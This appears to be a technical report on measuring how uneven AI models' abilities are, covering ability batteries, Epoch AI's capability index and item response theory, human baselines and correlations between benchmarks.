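Such uneven gains can make a profile smoother if the abilities that improve most started out behind. This happened in the first four domains of Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. GPT-4 scored 8 points for knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while GPT-5 scored 9 and 7. If reasoning kept improving faster after catching up with knowledge, the profile would become more uneven again.

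The 18 scales could in principle show when that happens, but only if their levels are comparable. Taking a standard deviation across them would mean treating the step from level 3 to level 4 as equally large in social understanding and in logic.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

The framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also has ten domains, but only some of them match those of Hendrycks and colleagues. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

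Mathematics and reading, in which GPT-5 has full marks, are no longer separate domains. Knowledge of mathematics and science is now part of memory, and reading is part of perception. Speed is not among the ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it everywhere. Attention, metacognition and social cognition are each a full domain. This regrouping alone could substantially change the spread of a model's scores.

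The framework improves on a set of pass marks by using human data. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and models the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high school education, and a model's score in each domain would be the percentage of them it outperforms. Each person would take the whole battery, so the results would also show how uneven each person's abilities are, which existing exam results do not.

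So far this is only a plan, and the three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), a company announcement, identified the five domains with the largest shortage of tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Because half of the ten domains lacked good tests in March 2026, earlier batteries may have missed strengths or weaknesses in those domains.

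### Objections to using a theory of human abilities

CHC theory describes differences between people. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on another, psychologists treat the two as signs of one ability. Scores on the same tests may not correlate among AI models. GPT-5's full marks for speech recognition and zero for rhythm suggest that auditory processing may not be a single ability in models. Researchers could instead derive the domains from models' own scores.

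Some human abilities may also mean little when applied to a machine. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed "not very insightful for AI systems", and these are two of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Speed is especially hard to interpret for reasoning models, which get better answers by taking longer. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode where thinking time varies automatically, and they note that the model is often slow in this mode. Leaving out both domains reduces the increase in spread from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but doesn't reverse it.

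The opposite problem is that a list of human abilities leaves out what people cannot do. Burnell and colleagues cite sensing distance with lasers and generating images directly. They also point out that language models take in text without seeing or hearing it, which has no human equivalent. Morris and colleagues warn that a human-based list may lead researchers to overlook such abilities. If models are strong in these abilities, their profiles are more uneven than a battery based on the list can show.

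A more practical difficulty is that software can make up for a missing ability. A model that stores nothing between conversations can reread its old notes, and one with unreliable recall can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness. They consider rereading long records computationally demanding and inadequate for work that builds on weeks of experience. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users never use the model without them. But they concede that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers.

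This disagreement matters for the trend because whether the standard deviation rises between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on the memory storage domain. A tester who gives credit for saved notes could find a more even profile without any change in the model. Such effects can be large. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning.

Psychologists also disagree about CHC theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to its critics. They use it mainly because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to test models for every ability CHC theory lists, but it does not establish that ten equally weighted domains are the right units for measuring spread.

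### Profiles of newer models

The ten-domain battery has been of little help with 2026 models. Hendrycks and colleagues' website shows profiles only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responded by comparing the model's published results with a wide range of proposed tests of general intelligence. The scores include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores vary widely, but the tests differ in difficulty and lack a shared human baseline. The paper adds that no one has directly tested GPT-6 Astra on some of the other proposed components of general intelligence.

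Researchers can use newer batteries to compare current models, but not to compare them with GPT-3 or GPT-4 unless someone also tests those. *GIM* (2026), which uses tasks that combine several mental abilities, found that models with similar overall scores had visibly different profiles across seven categories. If a trend line switches from one company's best model to another's, the switch itself can therefore change the spread, even without progress over time.

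## Statistical models that place all benchmarks on one ability scale

GPT-3 and the models of 2026 are hard to compare on the same test, because a test that GPT-3 could partly pass is too easy for the newer models, and GPT-3 would have failed nearly everything on a test that still challenges them. Schools face a similar problem when comparing pupils who sat different exams. One solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' abilities and tests' difficulties together, on one scale.

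The best-known application to AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI updates as new results come in. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs (calculated here), so most models had no score on most of the tests.

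### How scores become abilities

Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its ability along an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

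Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. On ARC-AGI, multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. On WeirdML, the product is 0.37 and the expected score is 59%.

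| Model's ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the known scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

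Models that took several tests link those that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard one both have a slope of 0.1:

- An old model took only the easy test and scored 50%, so its ability equals that test's difficulty.
- A new model took only the hard test and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above that test's difficulty.
- A third model took both. It scored 88% on the easy test, 20 points above its difficulty, and 27% on the hard test, 10 points below.

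The third model's results imply that the hard test is 30 points harder than the easy one, so the new model is 40 points ahead of the old one.

Some of the real links between benchmarks are weak. Epoch AI published data on three mathematics tests to illustrate the index. In that data, only five models have scores on both GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the mock contest (this report's count). The S-curve is nearly flat at such low scores, so the difference between 1% and 3% implies as large a gap in ability as the difference between 50% and 75%. A few lucky guesses could noticeably shift the estimated distance between the two tests. Links through other benchmarks reduce this problem.

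### What the scale does about floors and ceilings

Because the collection includes tests of varying difficulty, it can separate two strong models that both score close to 100% on an easy test, or two weak models that both score near zero on a hard one. The index can therefore keep rising after scores on individual benchmarks reach their ceilings. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

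The correction is incomplete for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The index also does not reach back to GPT-3, because Epoch AI's table of scores begins in February 2023. Its earliest GPT-3.5 model, from June 2023, has an ECI of 113, with a 90% interval from 105 to 118. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

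### Why a single index cannot show spread

These figures describe the pace of general progress. Each model has only one ECI, which can't show how much its abilities vary. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but in the index this gap reflects differences between the tests rather than uneven ability in the model.

A weakness that all AI models share does not show up in the results. If every AI model were poor at counting objects in pictures, the statistical model would assign a counting benchmark a high difficulty. Each AI model's low score would then match the score predicted from its ability, even if a child could pass the test.

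Deviations from a single ability scale still show how a model differs from other models. Ho and colleagues compared actual scores with predicted ones and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, a geography test with images, where Google's Gemini models did better. Principal component analysis, a way of finding the main dimensions in a set of scores, shows a similar pattern. Researchers could track the size of these deviations over time, but this would show only whether models were becoming more alike in their strengths and weaknesses. The deviations need not grow if all models become more jagged in the same way.

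A model's general score also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. Adding many coding tests would similarly raise the score of a model that is unusually good at code.

### Indexes for mathematics, software and hacking

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Comparing their slopes over time does not show whether abilities are diverging. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index is rescaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 on all of them.

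If software ability really grew twice as much as mathematical ability between those two models, both indexes would still show a gain of 20 points. The method removes the difference in growth that would show whether the gap between the two abilities had widened or narrowed over several years.

A model with a single ability scale can still detect a sudden jump, or a change in one company's models relative to the rest. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models have been consistently better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general score. That would make Claude's profile more typical of AI models, but not necessarily more like a person's.

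Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a recent jump on the cyber index. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% interval is wide (3 to 13 months). Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit known weaknesses in software, so the jump was in a fairly narrow skill.

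Later scores show no large gap between hacking and general ability. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave GPT-6 Astra 171 on the cyber index and 169 on the general one. GPT-5.4, released six months before GPT-6 Astra, had scored 157 on the cyber index and about 156.5 on the general one, so the cyber score rose by 14 points and the general score by about 12.5 (calculated here). This difference is well within the uncertainty of the scores, and the common scaling would have hidden any long-term difference in pace anyway.

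### Human groups on the scale

Epoch AI's index compares models only with each other. To add people, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of human test-takers as if they were models and estimated their abilities from published scores. It used the scale of the original paper, on which GPT-5 was the strongest model at 2.81:

| Human group | Estimated ability | When the best models passed it |
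|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performers | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The Lab gives a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last date. That is surprisingly narrow given that the top performers' level rests on only two scores, one from the best GeoBench player and one from a three-time gold medallist in the International Mathematical Olympiad. The interval covers uncertainty in the trend, but it can hardly cover error in the estimate of the top performers' level.

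The Lab had to drop eight of the 38 benchmarks to get this ranking, mostly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning. On those eight, average people ranked above both experts and skilled generalists.

Missing data was part of the reason, since the Lab had no scores for average people on hard benchmarks. When it filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most expert groups moved back above average people, but average people still ranked too high. The remaining problem is that different things are difficult for people and for models, so no single value of D suits both.

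Dropping the eight benchmarks solves this by removing many of the tests where models most clearly trail people. The crossing dates therefore apply to technical and scientific tests, and would be quite different for the full range of human abilities.

### Four axes instead of one

In a second study, from September 2026, the Lab kept all the benchmarks and gave every test-taker four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, w₁ to w₄, which determine how much each ability counts. With a difficulty d and a score from guessing of g, the expected score is:

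expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^−(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − d))

In the Lab's model, a benchmark can draw on several abilities, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The Lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all of those abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

The Lab named the four axes after seeing which benchmarks depended most on each one. It compared the best models with nine human groups, which ranged from average people to top performers and included two groups of high school students.

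| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Above average people, roughly level with skilled generalists, below experts | Experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology | Above all nine groups | None left |
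| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks such as software projects and paid remote work | Roughly level with skilled generalists | Committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question answering | Early reading and general knowledge tests | Not tested | No forecast |

Models lead in science partly because the tests reward recalling facts from many fields, while a specialist knows one field well. On one chemistry test, experts with chemistry doctorates scored 43%, and the best model scored 81%. The Lab itself doubts that this shows much about the ability to do research.

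The human groups rank above the models on the older question-answering axis, but the benchmarks that best define it were last run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored around 90%. The apparent human lead is therefore over old models and is not evidence about current ones.

The human groups' positions on the agentic axis are weakly supported. None of the three benchmarks that best define the axis appears in the Lab's list of human scores, so the positions come from a handful of results on other tests and from the assumptions built into the calculation.

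### How much the four axes depend on assumptions

The Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores per test-taker. With so little data, many different sets of axes fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different ones. The Lab therefore added two assumptions:

- Better-qualified groups of people are at least as good as less qualified ones at everything. An expert, for example, cannot be worse than a skilled generalist on any axis.
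- Each new model in a family, such as OpenAI's main GPT series, is probably better than the last. The expected gain is larger if more time has passed between releases, but the data can overrule it.

With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes but differed in where they placed human groups. Six runs gave the results in the table. The other four placed human groups much lower on the agentic axis and somewhat higher on fluid intelligence. In those four, models will soon have passed every human group on agentic tasks but remain below average people in fluid intelligence. The two sets of results fit the scores equally well.

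Even within the main solution, the 95% intervals for the crossing dates span several more years. The projections also assume that progress continues at the pace of the previous year and a half.

The four-axis model predicts the Lab's held-out scores far better than a single-axis model does. This is good evidence that one number leaves out important differences between test-takers, even if the exact position of each human group is uncertain.

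### What the axes imply about narrowing

If the projections are right, models will trail human experts in fewer areas by 2028, but their abilities may not become more even. Suppose a model is 2 units above experts in science and 1 unit below them in fluid intelligence, a gap of 3 units. If its successor is 5 units above experts in science and 1 unit above them in fluid intelligence, it beats them in both areas, but the gap has grown to 4 units.

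If progress were measured by the number of human groups a model has passed, measured unevenness would almost inevitably narrow. Every model since 2023 is above all the human groups on the science axis, so only progress on the other axes would count. The limit on z-scores in the jaggedness index has the same effect.

The assumption about model families can also hide uneven progress. If nobody has tested a new model on some kind of task, its estimated ability there still rises. An ability that has stalled may therefore appear to keep improving with the rest.

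The study's main solution is consistent with the weaker abilities catching up with science but does not establish it. The alternative solution shows a wider split between fluid intelligence and agentic tasks. Testing current models on the older benchmarks, and people on the agentic ones, would do more to settle the question than refining the statistics further.

### Does a point of ability always mean the same amount?

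Suppose two abilities rise from 1 and 2 to 4 and 6:

| | Weaker ability | Stronger ability | Difference | Difference between natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Later model | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.41 |

The gap doubles on the plain scale and shrinks by about 40% on the logarithmic one. The four values are in the same order on both scales, so we can't choose between the scales just by knowing which results are better.

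The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure of AI ability has a scale on which equal gains are known to be equal improvements. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature at 10 degrees as at 30, but there is no comparable reason to think that a gain of 10 ECI points is the same improvement at 120 as at 160.

The distances between models depend largely on the S-curve the statisticians chose. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the usual curve puts scores of 27% and 50% one unit apart, and 50% and 88% two units apart. Other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well and give different distances. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, the data would determine only the order of the models.

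The choice of scale can reverse a conclusion about real models. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their ability scale, so the step from GPT-4 to o1 is nearly twice as large as the step from o1 to GPT-5. They also give a formula that converts ability into a time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The formula gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 46 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5 (calculated here). Measured in minutes, the step from o1 to GPT-5 is about three times as large as the step from GPT-4 to o1.

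Another problem is that benchmarks change along with the models. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. According to the essay, the slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The essay suggests that this change in benchmarks, rather than faster general progress, might explain why the ECI began to rise faster in 2024. If so, a model that had improved mainly at reasoning could appear to have improved at everything.

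Some conclusions hold on any scale that preserves order. If the weaker ability rises from 1 to 4 while the stronger one stays at 6, the gap has narrowed. If the stronger ability rises while the weaker one stays the same, the gap has widened. When both improve, as they usually do from one generation to the next, the direction of the change can depend on the scale.

### Ways to give the scale a meaning

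Epoch AI says its scale is linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. It acknowledges that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

In item response theory, a unit of ability has a precise meaning if all tests have the same slope, because a given gain in ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on any question. This doesn't hold for the ECI, whose slopes differ. A gain of 10 points adds 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI (calculated here). Even with equal slopes, the unit would measure success at answering test questions, which may not be proportional to what people mean by ability in mathematics or programming.

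Anchoring the scale to differences between people makes it easier to interpret. In the Lab's first study, skilled generalists were 1.00 unit below experts, so one could express the gap between two of a model's abilities as a multiple of that distance. But scales of human ability have a similar problem. IQ test makers traditionally rank people and fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. Percentiles are safer, at least until a model beats everyone, because the share of people it beats is the same on any scale that keeps them in the same order.

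Working time has a true zero and the same unit in every domain. But people may need exponentially more time as tasks get harder, so steady growth in ability would look like exponential growth in minutes. In the essay, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability directly, that update would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI. A logarithmic scale avoids this odd result, but choosing it for that reason relies on a prior judgement about how much the models had improved.

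The gap between two abilities can also be measured as the time between the dates when each reaches the same human level. This avoids the choice between a plain and a logarithmic scale, because changing the scale does not change when a model passes a given group of people. In the Lab's main solution, models were already above skilled generalists in science in 2023 but matched them on agentic tasks only around August 2026, a delay of roughly three years or more.

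## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

A single score such as the ECI can predict results on dozens of benchmarks because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. This correlation does not show that the models' abilities are even, nor would a weakening of it show that they are becoming more uneven.

### The general factor and principal component analysis

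In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, and proposed a general factor to explain this. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) states that the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and that the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

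Researchers can use principal component analysis to look for a dimension of this kind in a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. They usually rescale each test first, so that a model's score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average of all the models. The first component is the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. If its weights are all positive and similar in size, it is close to a plain average, and researchers usually interpret it as general ability. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the differences that remain.

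The share of the variance that the first component covers depends mainly on the average correlation. If n tests all correlate with each other at r:

share of the first component = [1 + (n − 1) · r] / n

Four tests with correlations of 0.73 therefore give a share of 80%. Four unrelated tests give 25% if there are many models, and much more if there are few. Factor analysis is a related method that treats part of each test's variance as specific to that test.

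### A perfect correlation with a widening gap

Suppose three successive models take two tests:

| | Test A | Test B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Second model | 30 | 75 | 45 |
| Third model | 40 | 90 | 50 |

The correlation between the tests is 1, and the first component explains all the variance, but the gap between a model's two scores grows from 40 points to 50 across the models. Rescaling turns both tests' scores into −1.2, 0 and 1.2, which removes the gap before the analysis begins.

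Whether the gap grows depends on how much scores on test B rise for each extra point on test A. Here they rise by 1.5 points. If they rose by 0.5, the models would score 60, 65 and 70 on test B. The correlation would still be 1, but the gap would shrink from 40 points to 30.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond across 34 models released between June 2024 and March 2026. In the line that best predicts GPQA from SWE-bench, GPQA rises by about half a point for each extra point on SWE-bench. A model that scores 40% on SWE-bench should get about 67% on GPQA, and one that scores 80% should get about 87%, so the gap between the two scores shrinks from 27 points to 7. But the line that best predicts SWE-bench from GPQA implies a nearly constant gap (calculations made here). The correlation is the same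 for both lines, so it does not help to choose between them.

### How strong the correlations are

Ilić and Gignac took their data in March 2024 from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-copies, which left 591 of the 3,862 models. Their 12 tests covered common sense, reading, mathematics and several fields of knowledge, and most of the questions on specific subjects came from MMLU. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Based on CHC theory, they had expected four further groups of abilities, but they found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

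Both figures are higher than in people, partly because of the tests. Half of the 12 tests had more than 500 questions, which reduces the role of luck. The average correlation between the six shortest tests was 0.63. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, so they were more alike than the parts of a full intelligence test. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions on which generally stronger models did no better than weaker ones, which probably raised the correlations a little.

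Average scores in this study differed widely between tests despite the strong general factor. Models averaged 74% on Winogrande, which asks which of two words completes a sentence, and 18% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The standard deviation of the 12 test averages is 16.8 points (calculated for this report). Some of this spread exists because guessing earns 50% on Winogrande and almost nothing on GSM8K. The correlations between tests would be the same if all 12 averages were equal.

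Newer collections of scores also have a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the dominant factor explains almost 70%, and up to two more factors exceed the level expected from chance.

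Epoch AI uses rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. (Epoch AI's notes give 15 benchmarks and swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake.) A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on benchmarks in other categories as to its rank on others in the same category.

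### The influence of age and size

Newer AI models tend to do better on most benchmarks, which makes scores on different benchmarks correlate. Similarly, if children aged 5 to 15 took tests of reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, their scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), estimated capability and release date have a rank correlation of 0.88 across 757 models. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results from many years tend to correlate more strongly for this reason. One benchmark in its collection covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models released since December 2024.

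Differences in model size can also raise the correlations between benchmarks. In a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied 4,395 freely available models with between less than 1 billion and more than 140 billion parameters. The average rank correlation between 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and counting objects, was 0.64. It dropped to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size would predict, which is still about as high as the usual figure for people.

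A standard factor analysis of the same data produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tests share. Kearns then let an AI model's size influence its abilities and related abilities to scores by an S-shaped curve, which allows for floors and ceilings in the scores. With these changes, the dominant factor split into two that explained 41% and 36% of the shared variance, and a third factor explained 14%.

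Kearns concludes that the general factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve's allowance for floors and ceilings seems to have caused it. The new factors can also correlate with each other, so a general ability may still lie behind them. Kearns's model predicted results on left-out tests with a lower average error than an older method based on principal components, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

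More training computation seems to have raised general ability far more than any special strength. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), the highest values that models reach rise clearly with training computation on the first component, but hardly at all on the second and third. The gap between any two abilities could still have narrowed, stayed the same or widened.

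### The dimension called "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after removing the first component. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in missing scores using the five most similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance, less than in the studies above, perhaps because the benchmarks also include video and computer use.

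The second component has positive weights for tests in which a model carries out tasks on a computer or plays a complex game, and negative weights for tests of video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component are all Claude models, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

This component is only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. But it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding and long tasks, and Epoch AI uses it to discuss why benchmarks correlate. One possible explanation is that a single underlying ability drives all the scores, so any improvement in it improves all abilities. Another is that each ability needs separate work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI considers Claude's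 pattern weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's success in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The difference affects forecasts of spread because, if each ability needs separate work, a weak one will catch up only when a developer invests in it.

### Did the general factor weaken after reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tracked the general factor over time. He collected published scores for 39 models and 14 benchmarks from February 2019 to December 2025. Many scores are missing, so he compared periods using only the models with results on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

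| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| After the first reasoning models, from September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that the general factor was strongest while every company trained larger versions of similar models, and weakened when they began to specialise.

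The first and last periods have too few models to support this. If scores on the four tests were uncorrelated, the first component would explain about 72% of the variance on average with three models and about 60% with four (estimated here, assuming normally distributed scores). The 64% for reasoning models is therefore consistent with either a weaker general factor or none. Krakauer acknowledges in an appendix that his significance test does not work with four models and four tests, and calls the result for that period descriptive.

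*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is a slightly better source on early models. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. According to Kearns, the average correlation in that study was 0.56, and the models came out between June 2021 and January 2023. This is consistent with a rise in correlations after GPT-3's generation, but the study used different tasks from Krakauer's.

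The evidence for a general factor is stronger in the two middle periods. If the tests were unrelated, the first component would exceed about 64% with seven models, or 61% with eight, only one time in twenty. The actual values are 80% and 92%, so a general factor clearly existed in both periods, but the decline between them is uncertain. A single correlation of 0.90 from eight models has a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.98, and one of 0.73 from seven models has an interval from −0.05 to 0.96 (calculated for this report). Krakauer averages six correlations in each period, but this reduces the uncertainty only somewhat because all six come from the same few models. Adding GPQA Diamond as a fifth test gives a similar decline, from 92% to 77%.

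Krakauer also ran a cumulative analysis, adding models in order of release and recalculating each time. On the four tests, the first component never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. He argues that the old models hide the decline because they are weak at everything, which keeps the overall correlations high. This is plausible, since the first component dropped from 93% to 81% when he removed a straight-line time trend from the scores. But if the old models do hide the decline, the cumulative analysis cannot confirm it either. A statistical test found a turning point in early 2024 (p = 0.004), although Krakauer cautions that successive steps share nearly all their models and that the test does not distinguish a time trend from a change in structure.

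### Why correlations fall near the ceiling

The average score in the five-test comparison rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods. As scores approach a ceiling, the gaps between models shrink, and luck and faulty questions affect their ranking more. In Amin's data, the five best coding models are within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, while their GPQA scores span 9.1 points. Krakauer recognises that a benchmark stops being informative near its ceiling, but his comparison of periods does not correct for this.

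Correlations also fall when a group of models becomes more alike in overall strength, even without a ceiling. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general strength and a deviation specific to that test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general strength has a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the correlation between two tests is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.90. If general strength varies less, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the correlation is 64 / (64 + 25), or 0.72. These correlations are almost exactly Krakauer's averages for the two middle periods, although the models in the example are equally specialised in both groups.

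Another of his findings is largely a product of the method. After removing the general factor from five tests, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But removing an equally weighted average makes the remainders add up to zero for every model, so with five tests of equal variance, the average correlation between the remainders must be −0.25. The positive correlations are more informative. MATH was still positively correlated with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, which suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine calculation and code.

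More recent data show no collapse in the correlations. In Amin's study, 29 of the 34 models date from 2025 or later, and coding and science scores have a correlation of 0.72, about the same as Krakauer's average for mid-2024. However, the two studies use different tests, and Amin's models span nearly two years of progress, which probably raises the correlation.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

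Psychologists had a similar dispute about people. Spearman found an average correlation of 0.78 between test scores in a group with low ability and 0.47 in a group with normal ability. The idea that the general factor matters less among more able people became known as Spearman's law of diminishing returns. One explanation is that a weakness in some basic process limits all of a person's skills, while people without that weakness can be better at some skills than others.

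Critics attribute the pattern to the tests. Scores often vary less within able groups, which lowers correlations, as in the example above. Able groups may also find many of the questions too easy to need much general ability. In a 1995 experiment, Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the more able group and easier ones to the less able group. The law no longer held, and correlations were higher in the more able group.

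Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the pattern in artificial agents. He first tested 23 programs from a 2015 video game competition on five levels of each of 49 games. The average correlation between these 245 tasks was 0.11, and not clearly higher or lower among better programs. When he gave each group tasks suited to its ability, the correlation rose with ability in some comparisons, but the rise was statistically significant in only two of six.

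The second experiment used 256 randomly generated programs that acted in very simple simulated worlds. Their results on different tasks were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.004. The correlation increased very slightly with the programs' ability when the tasks were matched in difficulty.

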